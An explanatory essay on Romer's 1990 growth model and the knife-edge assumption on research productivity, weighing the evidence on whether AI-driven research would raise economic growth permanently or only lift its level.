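# Romer's fully endogenous growth model and the case for lasting AI acceleration

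## Romer's 1990 model and its equation for new ideas

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses one equation to model what happens to economic growth if AI takes over a large share of research. Depending on the value of one exponent, either growth speeds up permanently, or output rises once to a higher level and growth then returns to its old pace. At one particular value, more effective AI raises the long-run growth rate. At any lower value, growth lasts only if AI or other research inputs keep increasing. That particular value comes from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer, who chose it partly because it made the algebra easy.

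### Ideas as an economic good

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person keeps rising over decades. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, which was standard for a generation, capital alone cannot sustain growth because each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Lasting growth has to come from better technology, which improves at a rate the modeller assumes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2018* (2018) describes technological advances in such models as coming from external, or exogenous, sources. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *Paul Romer* (2019) that when Romer began work in the early 1980s, graduate students learned models in which nothing in the economy could influence productivity growth.

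*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) includes invention in the model as something people do for profit. It starts from a difference between ideas and most goods, which are rival, meaning that one person's use rules out another's. The ability to add is also rival, since it is in one person's head and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design is nonrival because, once it exists, any number of factories can use it at the same time. The owner's ability to keep others from using it is a separate property, called excludability, which depends on patents, secrecy and the law.

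A disk-drive firm illustrates why doubling every input, including design work, more than doubles output. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. If it adds a second factory and another 100 workers, it doubles the storage it produces, because it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and so designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. If output is F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

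These increasing returns make it hard to pay for ideas. If every rival input earns its marginal product (what one additional unit adds to output), those payments use up all the firm's revenue. A firm that sold drives at marginal cost could pay its workers and lenders but would never recover the cost of the engineering hours. Solow avoided the problem by treating technology as a free public input, and Kenneth Arrow avoided it by treating knowledge as a by-product of investment. Romer instead gave the inventor some market power.

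### Three sectors, and where the money for research comes from

The model has a research sector, a sector that makes producer durables (machines and other capital goods), and a sector that makes final goods. Researchers combine their human capital, meaning education and training, with the existing stock of knowledge and turn out designs. The stock of ideas, A, is literally a count of these designs. A firm that wants to make a new durable buys the design, gets a patent that never expires, and rents the durable to final-goods producers. Those producers combine it with labour L, with the human capital that is not in research, H_Y, and with every other durable so far invented:

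Y = H_Y^a · L^b · ∫ x(i)^(1−a−b) di

Here x(i) is the quantity of durable i. (Romer writes the exponents a and b as α and β, but β means something else below.) The integral treats each durable's contribution as separate, so an additional truck doesn't change the value of an additional computer. A new design therefore adds to output without making an old one obsolete, which Romer concedes is unrealistic.

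The patent holder is the only seller of its durable, so it charges a markup over cost and earns a profit every year. Firms bid for the design until its price equals the present value of those profits. The researchers receive that price, so monopoly profit funds research, and the durable maker earns only a normal return after paying for the design.

A patent stops others from making the patented widget, but anyone may read the patent application, learn from it and design what the paper calls a "wodget". Ideas are thus partly excludable, because the owner controls their use in production but not in further research. Every researcher can use the whole stock of knowledge, A, for free.

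### The ideas equation

On that basis Romer writes the output of new designs as

dA/dt = δ·H_A·A

where H_A is the human capital in research and δ is a productivity constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas:

g = δ·H_A

Output grows at this rate too. A constant research workforce produces exponential growth because every design makes all later researchers more productive. At 2 percent a year, the same number of researchers with the same training would produce about seven times as many designs annually after a century.

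Researchers have no reason to leave for manufacturing over that century, because wages rise at the same rate in both. In manufacturing, human capital works with an ever longer list of durables, and its marginal product is proportional to A. In research, a unit of human capital earns δ·A times the price of a design. When A doubles, both wages double.

Setting the two wages equal, A cancels, and what remains is H_Y = Λr/δ, with r the interest rate and Λ = a/((1−a−b)(a+b)), a constant made up of the production exponents. Since total human capital H is fixed and H_A = H − H_Y, growth is g = δH − Λr. A higher interest rate reduces the present value of future profits, and with it the amount of research. Households supply the other half of the solution. They accept a consumption path growing at rate g if r = ρ + σg, where ρ is their impatience (the rate at which they discount the future) and σ measures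 how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Substituting for r:

g = (δH − Λρ)/(σΛ + 1)

Growth is faster when human capital is more abundant, when research is more productive and when people are more patient. It does not depend on the number of workers, L. A larger L raises the return to human capital in both research and manufacturing, and with these functional forms the two effects cancel exactly, a result Romer calls fragile. If H is no larger than Λρ/δ, nobody does research and growth stops. Romer offers this as one possible reason why some economies have barely grown.

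Above that threshold, additional human capital raises the growth rate, a prediction economists call a scale effect. Two identical economies that had always been integrated would grow more than twice as fast as either would alone. A subsidy to research employment permanently raises the growth rate, just as a higher δ does. A subsidy to physical capital does not change the growth rate.

### What Romer assumed, and his reasons

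Romer makes four assumptions in the ideas equation. The two substantive ones are that more human capital in research yields more designs and that a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive. An engineer today may have trained for as many years as one a century ago, but can draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems. The other two assumptions concern functional form, namely that the output of designs is linear in H_A and that it is linear in A.

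The equation's linearity in H_A has little effect on how the model behaves over time, but its linearity in A makes unbounded growth possible. In this sense, Romer writes, unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than in proportion to A, wages would rise faster in manufacturing than in research, human capital would leave research, and growth would slow. Whether research opportunities are in fact petering out, he adds, is "an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve".

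He had three reasons for choosing linearity anyway. One was analytical convenience, and another was that recent history gave no sign of diminishing research opportunities. In *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*, a blog post on the evidence behind the 1990 paper, Romer (2015) notes that if income per person had always grown at 2 percent a year and stood at $40,000 in 2000, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to live on. Growth must therefore have sped up over the centuries, but this does not settle the exponent on A, because the number of people looking for ideas was rising too. Jones would later object that research effort also rose steeply during the twentieth century, without the faster growth that linearity implies.

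The last reason was that assumptions about very large values of A in the far future have little bearing on the paper's question, which is how other variables affect the growth of A. This is a fair defence for that question, but not for the question of whether a lasting rise in research raises growth forever, because that answer depends on the far future. The approximation can also be badly wrong within a working lifetime. In *A review of innovation-based growth models*, the Copenhagen economist Christian Groth (2010) raises a subsidy to capital from 40 to 56 percent in a related model where firms learn by investing. If the true learning parameter is 0.8 and the modeller rounds it up to 1, the simplified model can give twice the true capital intensity after 60 to 70 years.

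The disk-drive argument doesn't support linearity either. Jones makes this point by treating knowledge as an ordinary rival input, like machinery, while keeping the linear ideas equation. Output per person still grows exponentially. So nonrivalry and linearity are separate claims, and one can find the first compelling and reject the second.

### The general equation and its three regimes

Later work lets the exponents vary. With R for research effort (H_A in the original model), the general ideas equation is

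growth rate of A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains the two exponents by their usual nicknames. The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes". When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β represents "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same form, while many economics papers write the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt as φ, which equals 1 − β. Romer's model is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

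Now hold R constant, and let g₀ be the growth rate at the start. What happens next depends on the sign of β.

- **β above zero.** Growth fades. The growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), so with β = 1 an initial 2 percent falls to 1 percent after 50 years and to half a percent after 150. The stock of ideas still rises without limit, only ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- **β equal to zero.** Growth continues at g₀ indefinitely.
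- **β below zero.** Growth accelerates, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, 1/(|β|·g₀) years away.

Solow used the last regime to show how strong an assumption β = 0 is. In his example, which Groth reports, β is −0.05, only slightly below zero, and output becomes infinite in 200 years. That date depends heavily on the initial growth rate of 10 percent a year; with 2 percent, the same formula gives 1,000 years. Ord treats such a date as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

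The regimes give the two schools of growth theory their names. In *Robustness issues and scale effects*, Groth (2016) defines growth as fully endogenous if it continues without support from growth in any outside factor. Growth is semi-endogenous if it needs such support, usually from a growing population that supplies more researchers. Groth notes that the two differ only in parameter values, so "fully" does not imply a deeper theory.

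With β above zero and research effort growing at a steady rate n, long-run growth settles at λn/β, which depends on how fast research effort grows but not on its amount. If research effort doubles once and then grows at n as before, ideas arrive faster for a while and the stock of ideas rises above its old path. The larger stock makes further ideas harder to find, so growth falls back to λn/β. Output stays permanently higher than it would have been, which is a level effect. In Romer's case, doubling a constant research workforce permanently doubles the growth rate, which is a growth effect.

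Constant effort gives steady growth only if β = 0. Economists call this a knife-edge assumption because the slightest departure in either direction changes the long-run result completely. The replication argument cannot justify the exact value. It shows that a second factory doubles output by doubling the rival inputs, but not how much a larger stock of ideas helps the next researcher.

Still, the knife edge alone is not a reason to reject the model, because, as Romer pointed out in 1995, any model with steady exponential growth must contain a linear equation somewhere. Jones would put it in population growth, arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their number, and Groth sees it as an advantage of the semi-endogenous approach that it needs no further linearity. Ord raises a different doubt, which is that the three regimes assume research productivity varies as a power of A, and other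 forms behave differently. If dA/dt = A·log A, for example, A grows faster than exponentially forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

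## Why AI in research would raise growth for good in Romer's model

With β at zero, three premises lead to the conclusion that AI would speed up growth permanently:

1. AI raises effective research effort, and the rise lasts.
2. The growth rate is proportional to research effort.
3. Nothing else in the economy offsets the rise.

In Romer's equation, g = δ·H_A, growth is proportional to the human capital employed in research. Nothing in the 1990 model offsets this effect, although later fully endogenous models add an offset, in which new products spread research more thinly or faster innovation cuts into inventors' monopoly profits. The premise about AI is an empirical claim that could be false even if Romer was right about ideas.

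### How AI enters the model

Many of AI's possible effects on the economy would not change the growth rate in Romer's solution. If AI makes machines cheaper to build, or robots add to the supply of ordinary labour, the value of skilled work rises equally in research and manufacturing, so no skilled workers move between them. Output rises to a higher level and then grows at the old rate. AI therefore affects growth only if it contributes to research. Romer warns that with slightly different functional forms, cheaper machines or more labour could raise or lower the amount of research.

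The model has no obvious place for an AI researcher, since Romer assumes that labour and capital contribute nothing to research. A modeller can add AI in two ways. If AI is a tool that makes each researcher more productive, δ rises. In the solution g = (δH − Λρ)/(σΛ + 1), doubling δ more than doubles growth, because research now pays better and attracts people from manufacturing. If AI instead works alongside human researchers, as extra human capital that can only do research, growth rises by less than AI's own contribution, because faster growth raises the interest rate and some human researchers leave for manufacturing. Growth is permanently higher either way. The examples below start from R, the total effective research effort after people have moved between research and manufacturing.

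### Doubling research effort

In Romer's model, an economy with constant research effort grows at a constant rate, say 2 percent a year. If AI permanently doubles that effort, growth rises to 4 percent forever, and after t years output is e^(0.02t) times what it would have been without the doubling.

The semi-endogenous economy has λ = 1 and β = 3, close to an estimate examined in the next section. Even without AI, its research effort must grow at 6 percent a year for the economy to grow at 2 percent. With these exponents, A³ increases each year by an amount proportional to research effort. If A starts at 1, A³ = e^(0.06t) on the old path. Doubling effort at t = 0 doubles every later increase, so A³ becomes 2e^(0.06t) − 1. Dividing the new path by the old one and taking the cube root gives the gain in output, (2 − e^(−0.06t))^(1/3).

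| Years after the doubling | Romer: growth rate | Romer: output relative to old path | Semi-endogenous: growth rate | Semi-endogenous: output relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.22 | 2.8% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 4% | 2.72 | 2.1% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 4% | 7.39 | 2.0% | 1.26 (the ceiling) |

Growth initially jumps to 4 percent in both economies, but in the semi-endogenous one, half of the extra growth disappears within seven years. Even so, after five years output is 11 percent above its old path in Romer's economy and 8 percent above it in the other. A forecaster could easily miss that difference amid other uncertainties.

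Forecasts for the next few years therefore depend little on which equation the forecaster chooses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, uses the semi-endogenous equation with λ = 1 and β of about 2.86. In its most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Research spending rises in proportion to GDP, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by then. Nearly all the additional output comes from AI doing existing work and from the investment that follows.

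Setting β to zero would barely change that result. By 2030 the additional research raises the growth rate of A by around 30 percent, while the ideas it has already produced lower that rate by less than 2 percent (2.86 × 0.61). Korinek and colleagues consider their innovation effects a likely lower bound for a different reason: their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

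The two equations diverge sooner if research effort rises more. If effort rises tenfold rather than twofold, output after five years is 2.5 times what it would have been without the rise in Romer's model, and 1.5 times in the semi-endogenous model.

### Fixed, growing and self-expanding AI effort

The doubling example assumes that AI's contribution grows as fast as human research, so in the semi-endogenous economy AI effort must grow at 6 percent a year. Other assumptions about AI effort give very different results.

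Suppose AI adds a fixed amount of research, equal to what people do at the start. In Romer's economy this is the same doubling as before, and growth stays at 4 percent. In the semi-endogenous economy human research keeps growing, so the fixed addition is a shrinking share of the total. The gain in the level of output peaks at 11 percent after about 17 years and then shrinks towards zero.

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate because the economy keeps adding computers. In Romer's model, the economic growth rate is proportional to research effort, so it rises by the same percentage each year. If effort grows at 5 percent a year, the economic growth rate doubles every 14 years, from 2 percent to 4 and then to 8. In the semi-endogenous model, economic growth settles at a constant rate. If effort grows at 12 percent a year instead of 6, that rate is 4 percent instead of 2, but only while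 effort continues to grow that fast.

That constant rate could still be very high. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) consider AI software as capable and efficient as the human brain. They estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers with such software, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock's computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If total research effort grew at that pace, then with λ = 1 and β = 3 growth would settle at about 28 percent a year. That pace could not last indefinitely, because the chips have to be built. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US GDP, which leaves room for a long expansion.

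The most explosive case is one in which AI does all the research and the economy devotes a constant share of its output to it. With a constant population, output is proportional to A, so research effort is too. Romer's equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02·A², and its solution is

A = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

Growth reaches 4 percent in year 25, 10 percent in year 40 and 20 percent in year 45, and A is infinite in year 50. The model must stop fitting before then, and Ord suggests one reason is that each trip around the feedback loop, from one improvement to the next, takes time. If each round takes at least some fixed time, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement per round. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the same arrangement produces no explosion, because A grows as the square root of 1 + 0.04t and growth falls to 0.7 percent by year 50.

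### Lasting acceleration without Romer's assumption

Self-expanding AI research can nevertheless speed up growth permanently when ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek start from an economy in which producing goods still requires people but machines can do research. The stock of machines grows with output, and output is proportional to A times the labour force L. Putting A·L in place of R in the ideas equation gives

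growth rate of A ∝ L^λ·A^(λ−β)

The feedback from output to research adds λ to the exponent on A. With a constant labour force, growth accelerates towards infinity if λ exceeds β, stays constant if the two are equal, and fades if β is larger. Automating research therefore moves the knife edge, the value of β at which growth is constant, from 0 to λ. Romer's model, in which β = 0, is now well inside the explosive range. Growth also explodes in models where ideas get harder to find, provided β is less than λ.

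A common estimate of λ/β is about one-third, and at that value growth fades unless the population grows. Growth is steady when the increase in L^λ exactly cancels the decline in A^(λ−β), which requires A to grow at λ/(β − λ) times the rate of population growth. Before automation the multiple was λ/β. With λ/β at one-third, automating research raises the multiple from one-third to one-half, so long-run growth is permanently 50 percent faster. The absolute gain is small. If population grows at 1 percent a year, output per person grows at 0.5 percent instead of 0.33 percent, and if population stops growing, the long-run gain disappears.

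The ratio λ/β could be higher for AI researchers than for human ones. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek discuss, find that the average ability of researchers has declined as research has employed a larger share of the population. AI avoids this problem because a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three-fifths without the decline in ability. By the formula above, automation would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times the rate of population growth. Developers can also build larger AI systems instead of running more of them, which might reduce duplication and so raise λ.

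Some fields that matter for AI appear to be above the threshold for explosive growth. Semiconductor efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which implies a ratio of about 5, and estimates for software efficiency are above 1. These figures attribute all of a field's progress to its own research, though some of that progress may have come from research elsewhere. They also leave out other inputs. If better technology requires data from real economic activity as well as research, progress would eventually depend on how fast the economy produces such data, even with very many virtual researchers.

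### Research tasks that AI cannot do

All these cases assume that AI can raise total research effort without limit. But research consists of many tasks, and the ones that still need people can hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones connect this to William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They find that this mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

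A model of tasks that Trammell and Korinek use for the production of goods shows how tight the limit could be in research. Suppose research combines many equally important tasks, AI takes over a share b of them and does them at unlimited speed, and people move to the remaining ones. Research output then rises by a factor of at most

(1 − b)^(−1/(1−s))

where s is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With s = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative cost of a task raises its relative use by only about 5 percent. Automating half of all research tasks then raises research output at most fourfold. If tasks could not replace each other at all (s = 0), the limit would be twofold, because people would simply have twice as much time for each remaining task.

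The limit rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. With s = 0.5, it is about 2 when AI does 30 percent of them, 16 at 75 percent and 100 at 90 percent. Korinek and colleagues use s = 0.5 for tasks in the economy as a whole, but research tasks may be easier or harder to substitute for one another.

In Romer's model, such a bottleneck limits how much growth rises, but the rise is still permanent. Quadrupling research effort would permanently raise growth from 2 to 8 percent. In the semi-endogenous example, the same increase in effort would leave output at most 59 percent above its old path. With the bottleneck, growth can keep accelerating only if AI continues to take over new tasks. If each year AI took over 5 percent of the research tasks that people still did, and there were always enough computers, effective research effort would grow at about 10 percent a year, and the growth rate in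 Romer's model would keep rising too.

### Measuring AI's contribution to research

Trammell and Korinek cite a study that found that, of 11 occupational groups, scientists and researchers are the most exposed to language models. Exposure indicates which tasks AI could affect, but not how much more research gets done. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a more direct measurement for one part of AI research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

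In the study, AI models worked on eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data for language models. The model proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran them on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts worked with the same agent under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95 percent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

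On these problems, doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing time available for experiments, so it raises effective research effort. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this continued across all of research, capacity would grow steadily and the growth rate in Romer's model would keep rising. But the faster trend covers less than a year. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has not accelerated in the same way and has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Diminishing returns within each problem could explain why results improve much more slowly than efficiency, although benchmark scores do not measure A.

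Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 solutions that the models submitted and about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Every component was already in the existing literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result does not show that AI is behind people on these problems. It suggests that the models have improved mainly by tuning and recombining known methods, and progress could slow if further gains require invention.

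The tests left out some parts of research where people may still be the bottleneck. The models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving, and a fast, reliable score showed them how well they were doing. When the researchers withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

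## The evidence on whether ideas get harder to find

More research effort from AI would raise growth in proportion only if Romer's equation is right. The rise in research effort since the 1930s provides a test. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the effective number of US researchers, measured as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of graduates, has risen 23-fold over that period. Under Romer's equation, an economy growing at 2 percent a year at the start would have been growing at 46 percent by the end. Productivity growth instead stayed flat or declined.

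Jones made this objection in 1995, in the paper that introduced the semi-endogenous model. Romer had assumed a constant supply of human capital. If population growth keeps adding researchers, growth in his model has no steady rate, and Jones describes it as exploding.

Romer's prediction fits the evidence better over a much longer period. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth rose with the size of the world's population over thousands of years. But this pattern does not require β to be zero. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, so the number of potential inventors rose along with A. As with automated research, this feedback can speed up growth even if β is above zero, as long as it is not too large.

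### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested the premise for individual products and firms as well as for the whole economy. According to Jones's summary in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), they divide the growth rate of A by research effort to get research productivity, which is constant in Romer's model. A steady fall in research productivity points to a β above zero.

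For computer chips, A is the number of transistors that fit on a chip. It doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Research effort is the combined R&D of chip companies, from Fairchild and Texas Instruments to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. By the end of the period, the industry needed 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s to keep density growing at the same pace. If β had been zero, this increase in research would have raised the growth rate 18-fold.

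The estimate of β comes from comparing the growth rates of research effort and A. With λ = 1, A grows steadily only if research effort grows β times as fast. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and the mid-2010s, or about 6.6 percent a year. Dividing this by A's growth rate of 35 percent a year gives a β of about 0.2, which Jones elsewhere rounds to a quarter.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for the productivity of corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat, for mortality from cancer and heart disease, and for publicly traded firms. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. They found a β above zero in almost every case, with values of about 1 for firms, 3 for the whole economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Each time A doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research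 if β is 3, compared with 15 percent more if β is 0.2.

Research productivity typically fell by about 5 percent a year, which halves it every 14 years. It fell faster each year for chips than for the whole economy. But β measures how much research productivity falls per unit of progress rather than per year, so it is much lower for chips because they improved so quickly.

### What the data cannot separate

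All these estimates assume that λ is 1. Because steady growth equals λn/β, the data identify only the ratio λ/β. An economy with λ = 1 and β = 3 would have the same steady growth as one with λ = 1/3 and β = 1. The ratio also determines the eventual gain from doubling research effort, which is a factor of 2^(λ/β), or 26 percent in both cases. But the gain arrives more slowly when both parameters are small.

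Trammell and Korinek point out that some fully endogenous theories amount to setting both λ and β to zero. Ideas then get no harder to find, but additional researchers contribute nothing to growth. Suppose instead that only β is zero, and that research would have raised the growth rate by 50 percent since the 1930s if an unrelated drag on the economy had not offset the increase. A 23-fold rise in research effort would then imply a λ of only 0.13, and doubling research would raise growth from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. Keeping β at zero in this way means giving up the assumption that growth is proportional to research effort, and the case for a large and lasting AI acceleration depends on that assumption.

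Another possibility is that effective research effort has grown less than the figures suggest. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10 percent to 37 percent, and the share working in research roughly tripled. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent as a result. Part of their evidence is that graduates who left research had earned about 8 percent less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

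However, they infer most of the decline from the widening spread of graduates' earnings, assuming that selection explains all of the widening. If pay gaps changed for other reasons, the estimate could be too high or too low. Taken at face value, the estimate multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85, raising the ratio λ/β from about one-third to three-fifths. With λ = 1, that lowers β for the whole economy from 3 to about 1.7, still far from zero.

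### New products and patents

Jones and his co-authors collected evidence on individual products partly to test later fully endogenous models, which apply Romer's assumption to each product line. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept that improvements to any one product run out, but argue that growth can continue because new products bring new room for improvement. Digital cameras, for example, opened up work on sensors and image processing when film cameras had little left to improve.

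This argument requires the initial quality of new products to rise in proportion to the average quality of existing ones. If new products always started at the same quality, the gains would disappear whenever old products left the market, and long-run growth would again depend on population. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than earlier ones did. This supports the claim that initial quality rises, but not that it rises in exact proportion, so the model still assumes a linear relationship that needs its own defence. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, agrees that the product-level evidence does not settle the matter, but still thinks that research productivity has fallen mostly because ideas are getting harder to find.

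Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that dividing output growth by research effort shows whether ideas are getting harder to find only if growth in ideas translates one-for-one into growth in output. Changes in regulation or competition could break that link. They also object that a researcher who can choose a different β for each industry and period can fit any data.

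They therefore examined the two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They matched patents to Census records of all private US employers from 1977 to 2021, when R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Patents per dollar of R&D rose overall. They fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies relied on, but even for these firms, citations and breakthrough patents per dollar increased. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent typically obtained 2.6 percent more patents; by 2016 the figure was 4.8 percent. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. The growth that firms' own patents do not explain fell, especially after 2002.

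These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3, if patents are a good count of ideas. In the general equation with λ = 1, new ideas per unit of research vary as A^(1−β). As A grows, they should fall steeply if β is 3, stay constant if β is 1, and rise if β is below 1. For β to be zero, they must rise as fast as the stock of ideas itself. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and be getting scarcer.

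If something other than scarce ideas is holding back growth, removing it could make additional AI research more valuable than the aggregate β implies. But for Romer's equation to hold, that obstacle must have cancelled nearly all the effect of a threefold rise in R&D since 1977, and similar obstacles must have done the same in earlier decades. Fort and colleagues suggest that the obstacle may be that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. This would hardly help Romer's case, because in his model those gains are what keep growth going.

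### How much a near miss matters

Some economists would reject a β of exactly zero without looking at the data. Solow wrote in 1994, about earlier models that need exactly constant returns to capital, that one must "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". But a small departure from zero can take centuries to make a large difference.

With constant research effort, growth that starts at 2 percent is still 1.67 percent after 100 years if β is 0.1, but only 0.67 percent if β is 1. A β slightly below zero also takes a long time to have a visible effect. If β is −0.1, A becomes infinite in year 500, or in year 250 if research effort doubles at the start.

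Now suppose β is above zero and effort doubles once. If A starts at 1, then A^β equals 1 + 0.04βt with the doubling and 1 + 0.02βt without it. The gain in output is the ratio of the first to the second, raised to the power 1/β, which approaches 2^(1/β) over time.

| β (with λ = 1) | Where the value comes from | Growth after 100 years without the doubling | Output gain 100 years after the doubling | Eventual output gain |
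|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Romer | 2% | 7.4-fold | No limit |
| 0.1 | Hypothetical near miss | 1.67% | 4.7-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 1.43% | 3.5-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | Firms | 0.67% | 1.67-fold | 2-fold |
| 1.7 | Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.46% | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | Whole economy | 0.29% | 1.23-fold | 1.26-fold |

At a β of 0.1, the gain is technically a level effect, but it takes about 3,200 years to reach half of its ceiling. Over decades or a few centuries, this is close to a permanent acceleration. The argument for lasting acceleration therefore requires β to be small, though not necessarily zero, but estimates of β for the whole economy are not small.

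The same holds when research effort keeps growing. Jones considers an economy whose growth has jumped to 2 percent and will eventually return to 1 percent. Growth takes 203 years to fall halfway back to 1 percent if β is 0.2, but 14 years if β is 3.

Repeated level effects can still sustain growth for a long time. In Jones's rough accounting of US growth since the 1950s, which sets λ/β at one-third, population growth explains only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in income per person. The rising share of people in research contributes 0.7 points and better education 0.5. Most of the rest comes from higher employment and a better allocation of workers and capital. Apart from population growth, none of these sources can contribute forever, so by this accounting growth could slow markedly. AI could delay the slowdown by repeatedly raising research effort, even if no single increase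 permanently raises the growth rate.

### Lasting growth without exact linearity

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, argue that the knife edge comes from the power function economists usually choose for research. Growth can continue with constant effort as long as the growth rate of A approaches a positive number as A becomes very large. Before then, returns to knowledge may fall, rise or alternate between the two. Additional knowledge only has to keep producing at least some new ideas, however much people already know.

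Dalgaard and Kreiner's example combines knowledge and research labour with a constant elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, growth falls towards a positive floor even with a constant population. If it is below 1, growth in knowledge eventually falls to the rate of population growth. A power function sets the elasticity at exactly 1, but they see no particular reason to believe that value and doubt that anyone can estimate the true elasticity.

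This defence makes perpetual growth more plausible, but not lasting acceleration. In their example with the elasticity above 1, the floor does not depend on research effort or policy. Doubling research would raise growth for a while before it returned to the same floor. Other functions could make the floor rise with effort. A century of rising research and flat growth might even be the approach to such a floor, with more research offsetting a temporary fall in research productivity. Past data cannot rule this out, since they cover only the values of A the economy has already passed through. Jones concedes a related point about the semi-endogenous model, which needs β to stay constant. Ideas might instead resemble a diamond mine, with rich veins between poor ones.

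*Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?* (Cozzi 2023) combines the two theories in a single model. One source of growth depends on the number of researchers and weakens as A rises. The other depends on the share of the population that does research. If the economy cannot grow without the semi-endogenous source, that source determines long-run growth, which is again λn/β. If it can, the fully endogenous source takes over whenever population growth is slow enough. For example, if the fully endogenous source alone would produce 1 percent growth and λ/β is one-third, it takes over when population growth is below 3 percent a year.

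Research productivity falls in both cases, so the findings of Bloom and colleagues do not show which one holds. Cozzi proposes testing whether fewer researchers, working from the same stock of ideas, always produce fewer new ideas. If they do, the semi-endogenous source is essential. The fully endogenous source depends on the share of the population doing research, so if the population and the number of researchers both halved, that source alone would produce as many ideas as before. Half as many researchers would probably find fewer ideas, which favours the semi-endogenous result. Even where the fully endogenous source dominates, the research share cannot exceed 100 percent, so, unlike in Romer's equation, more research effort cannot raise growth without limit.

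Dropping strict linearity, which holds when β is zero, also makes nonrivalry essential to growth. With β and λ both at 1, total knowledge grows only as fast as the population in the long run. If people had to divide knowledge among themselves, as they do machines, knowledge per person would stop growing, and so would income per person. Because everyone can use every idea, income per person grows with total knowledge. Jones therefore regards linearity as a distraction from Romer's main contribution.

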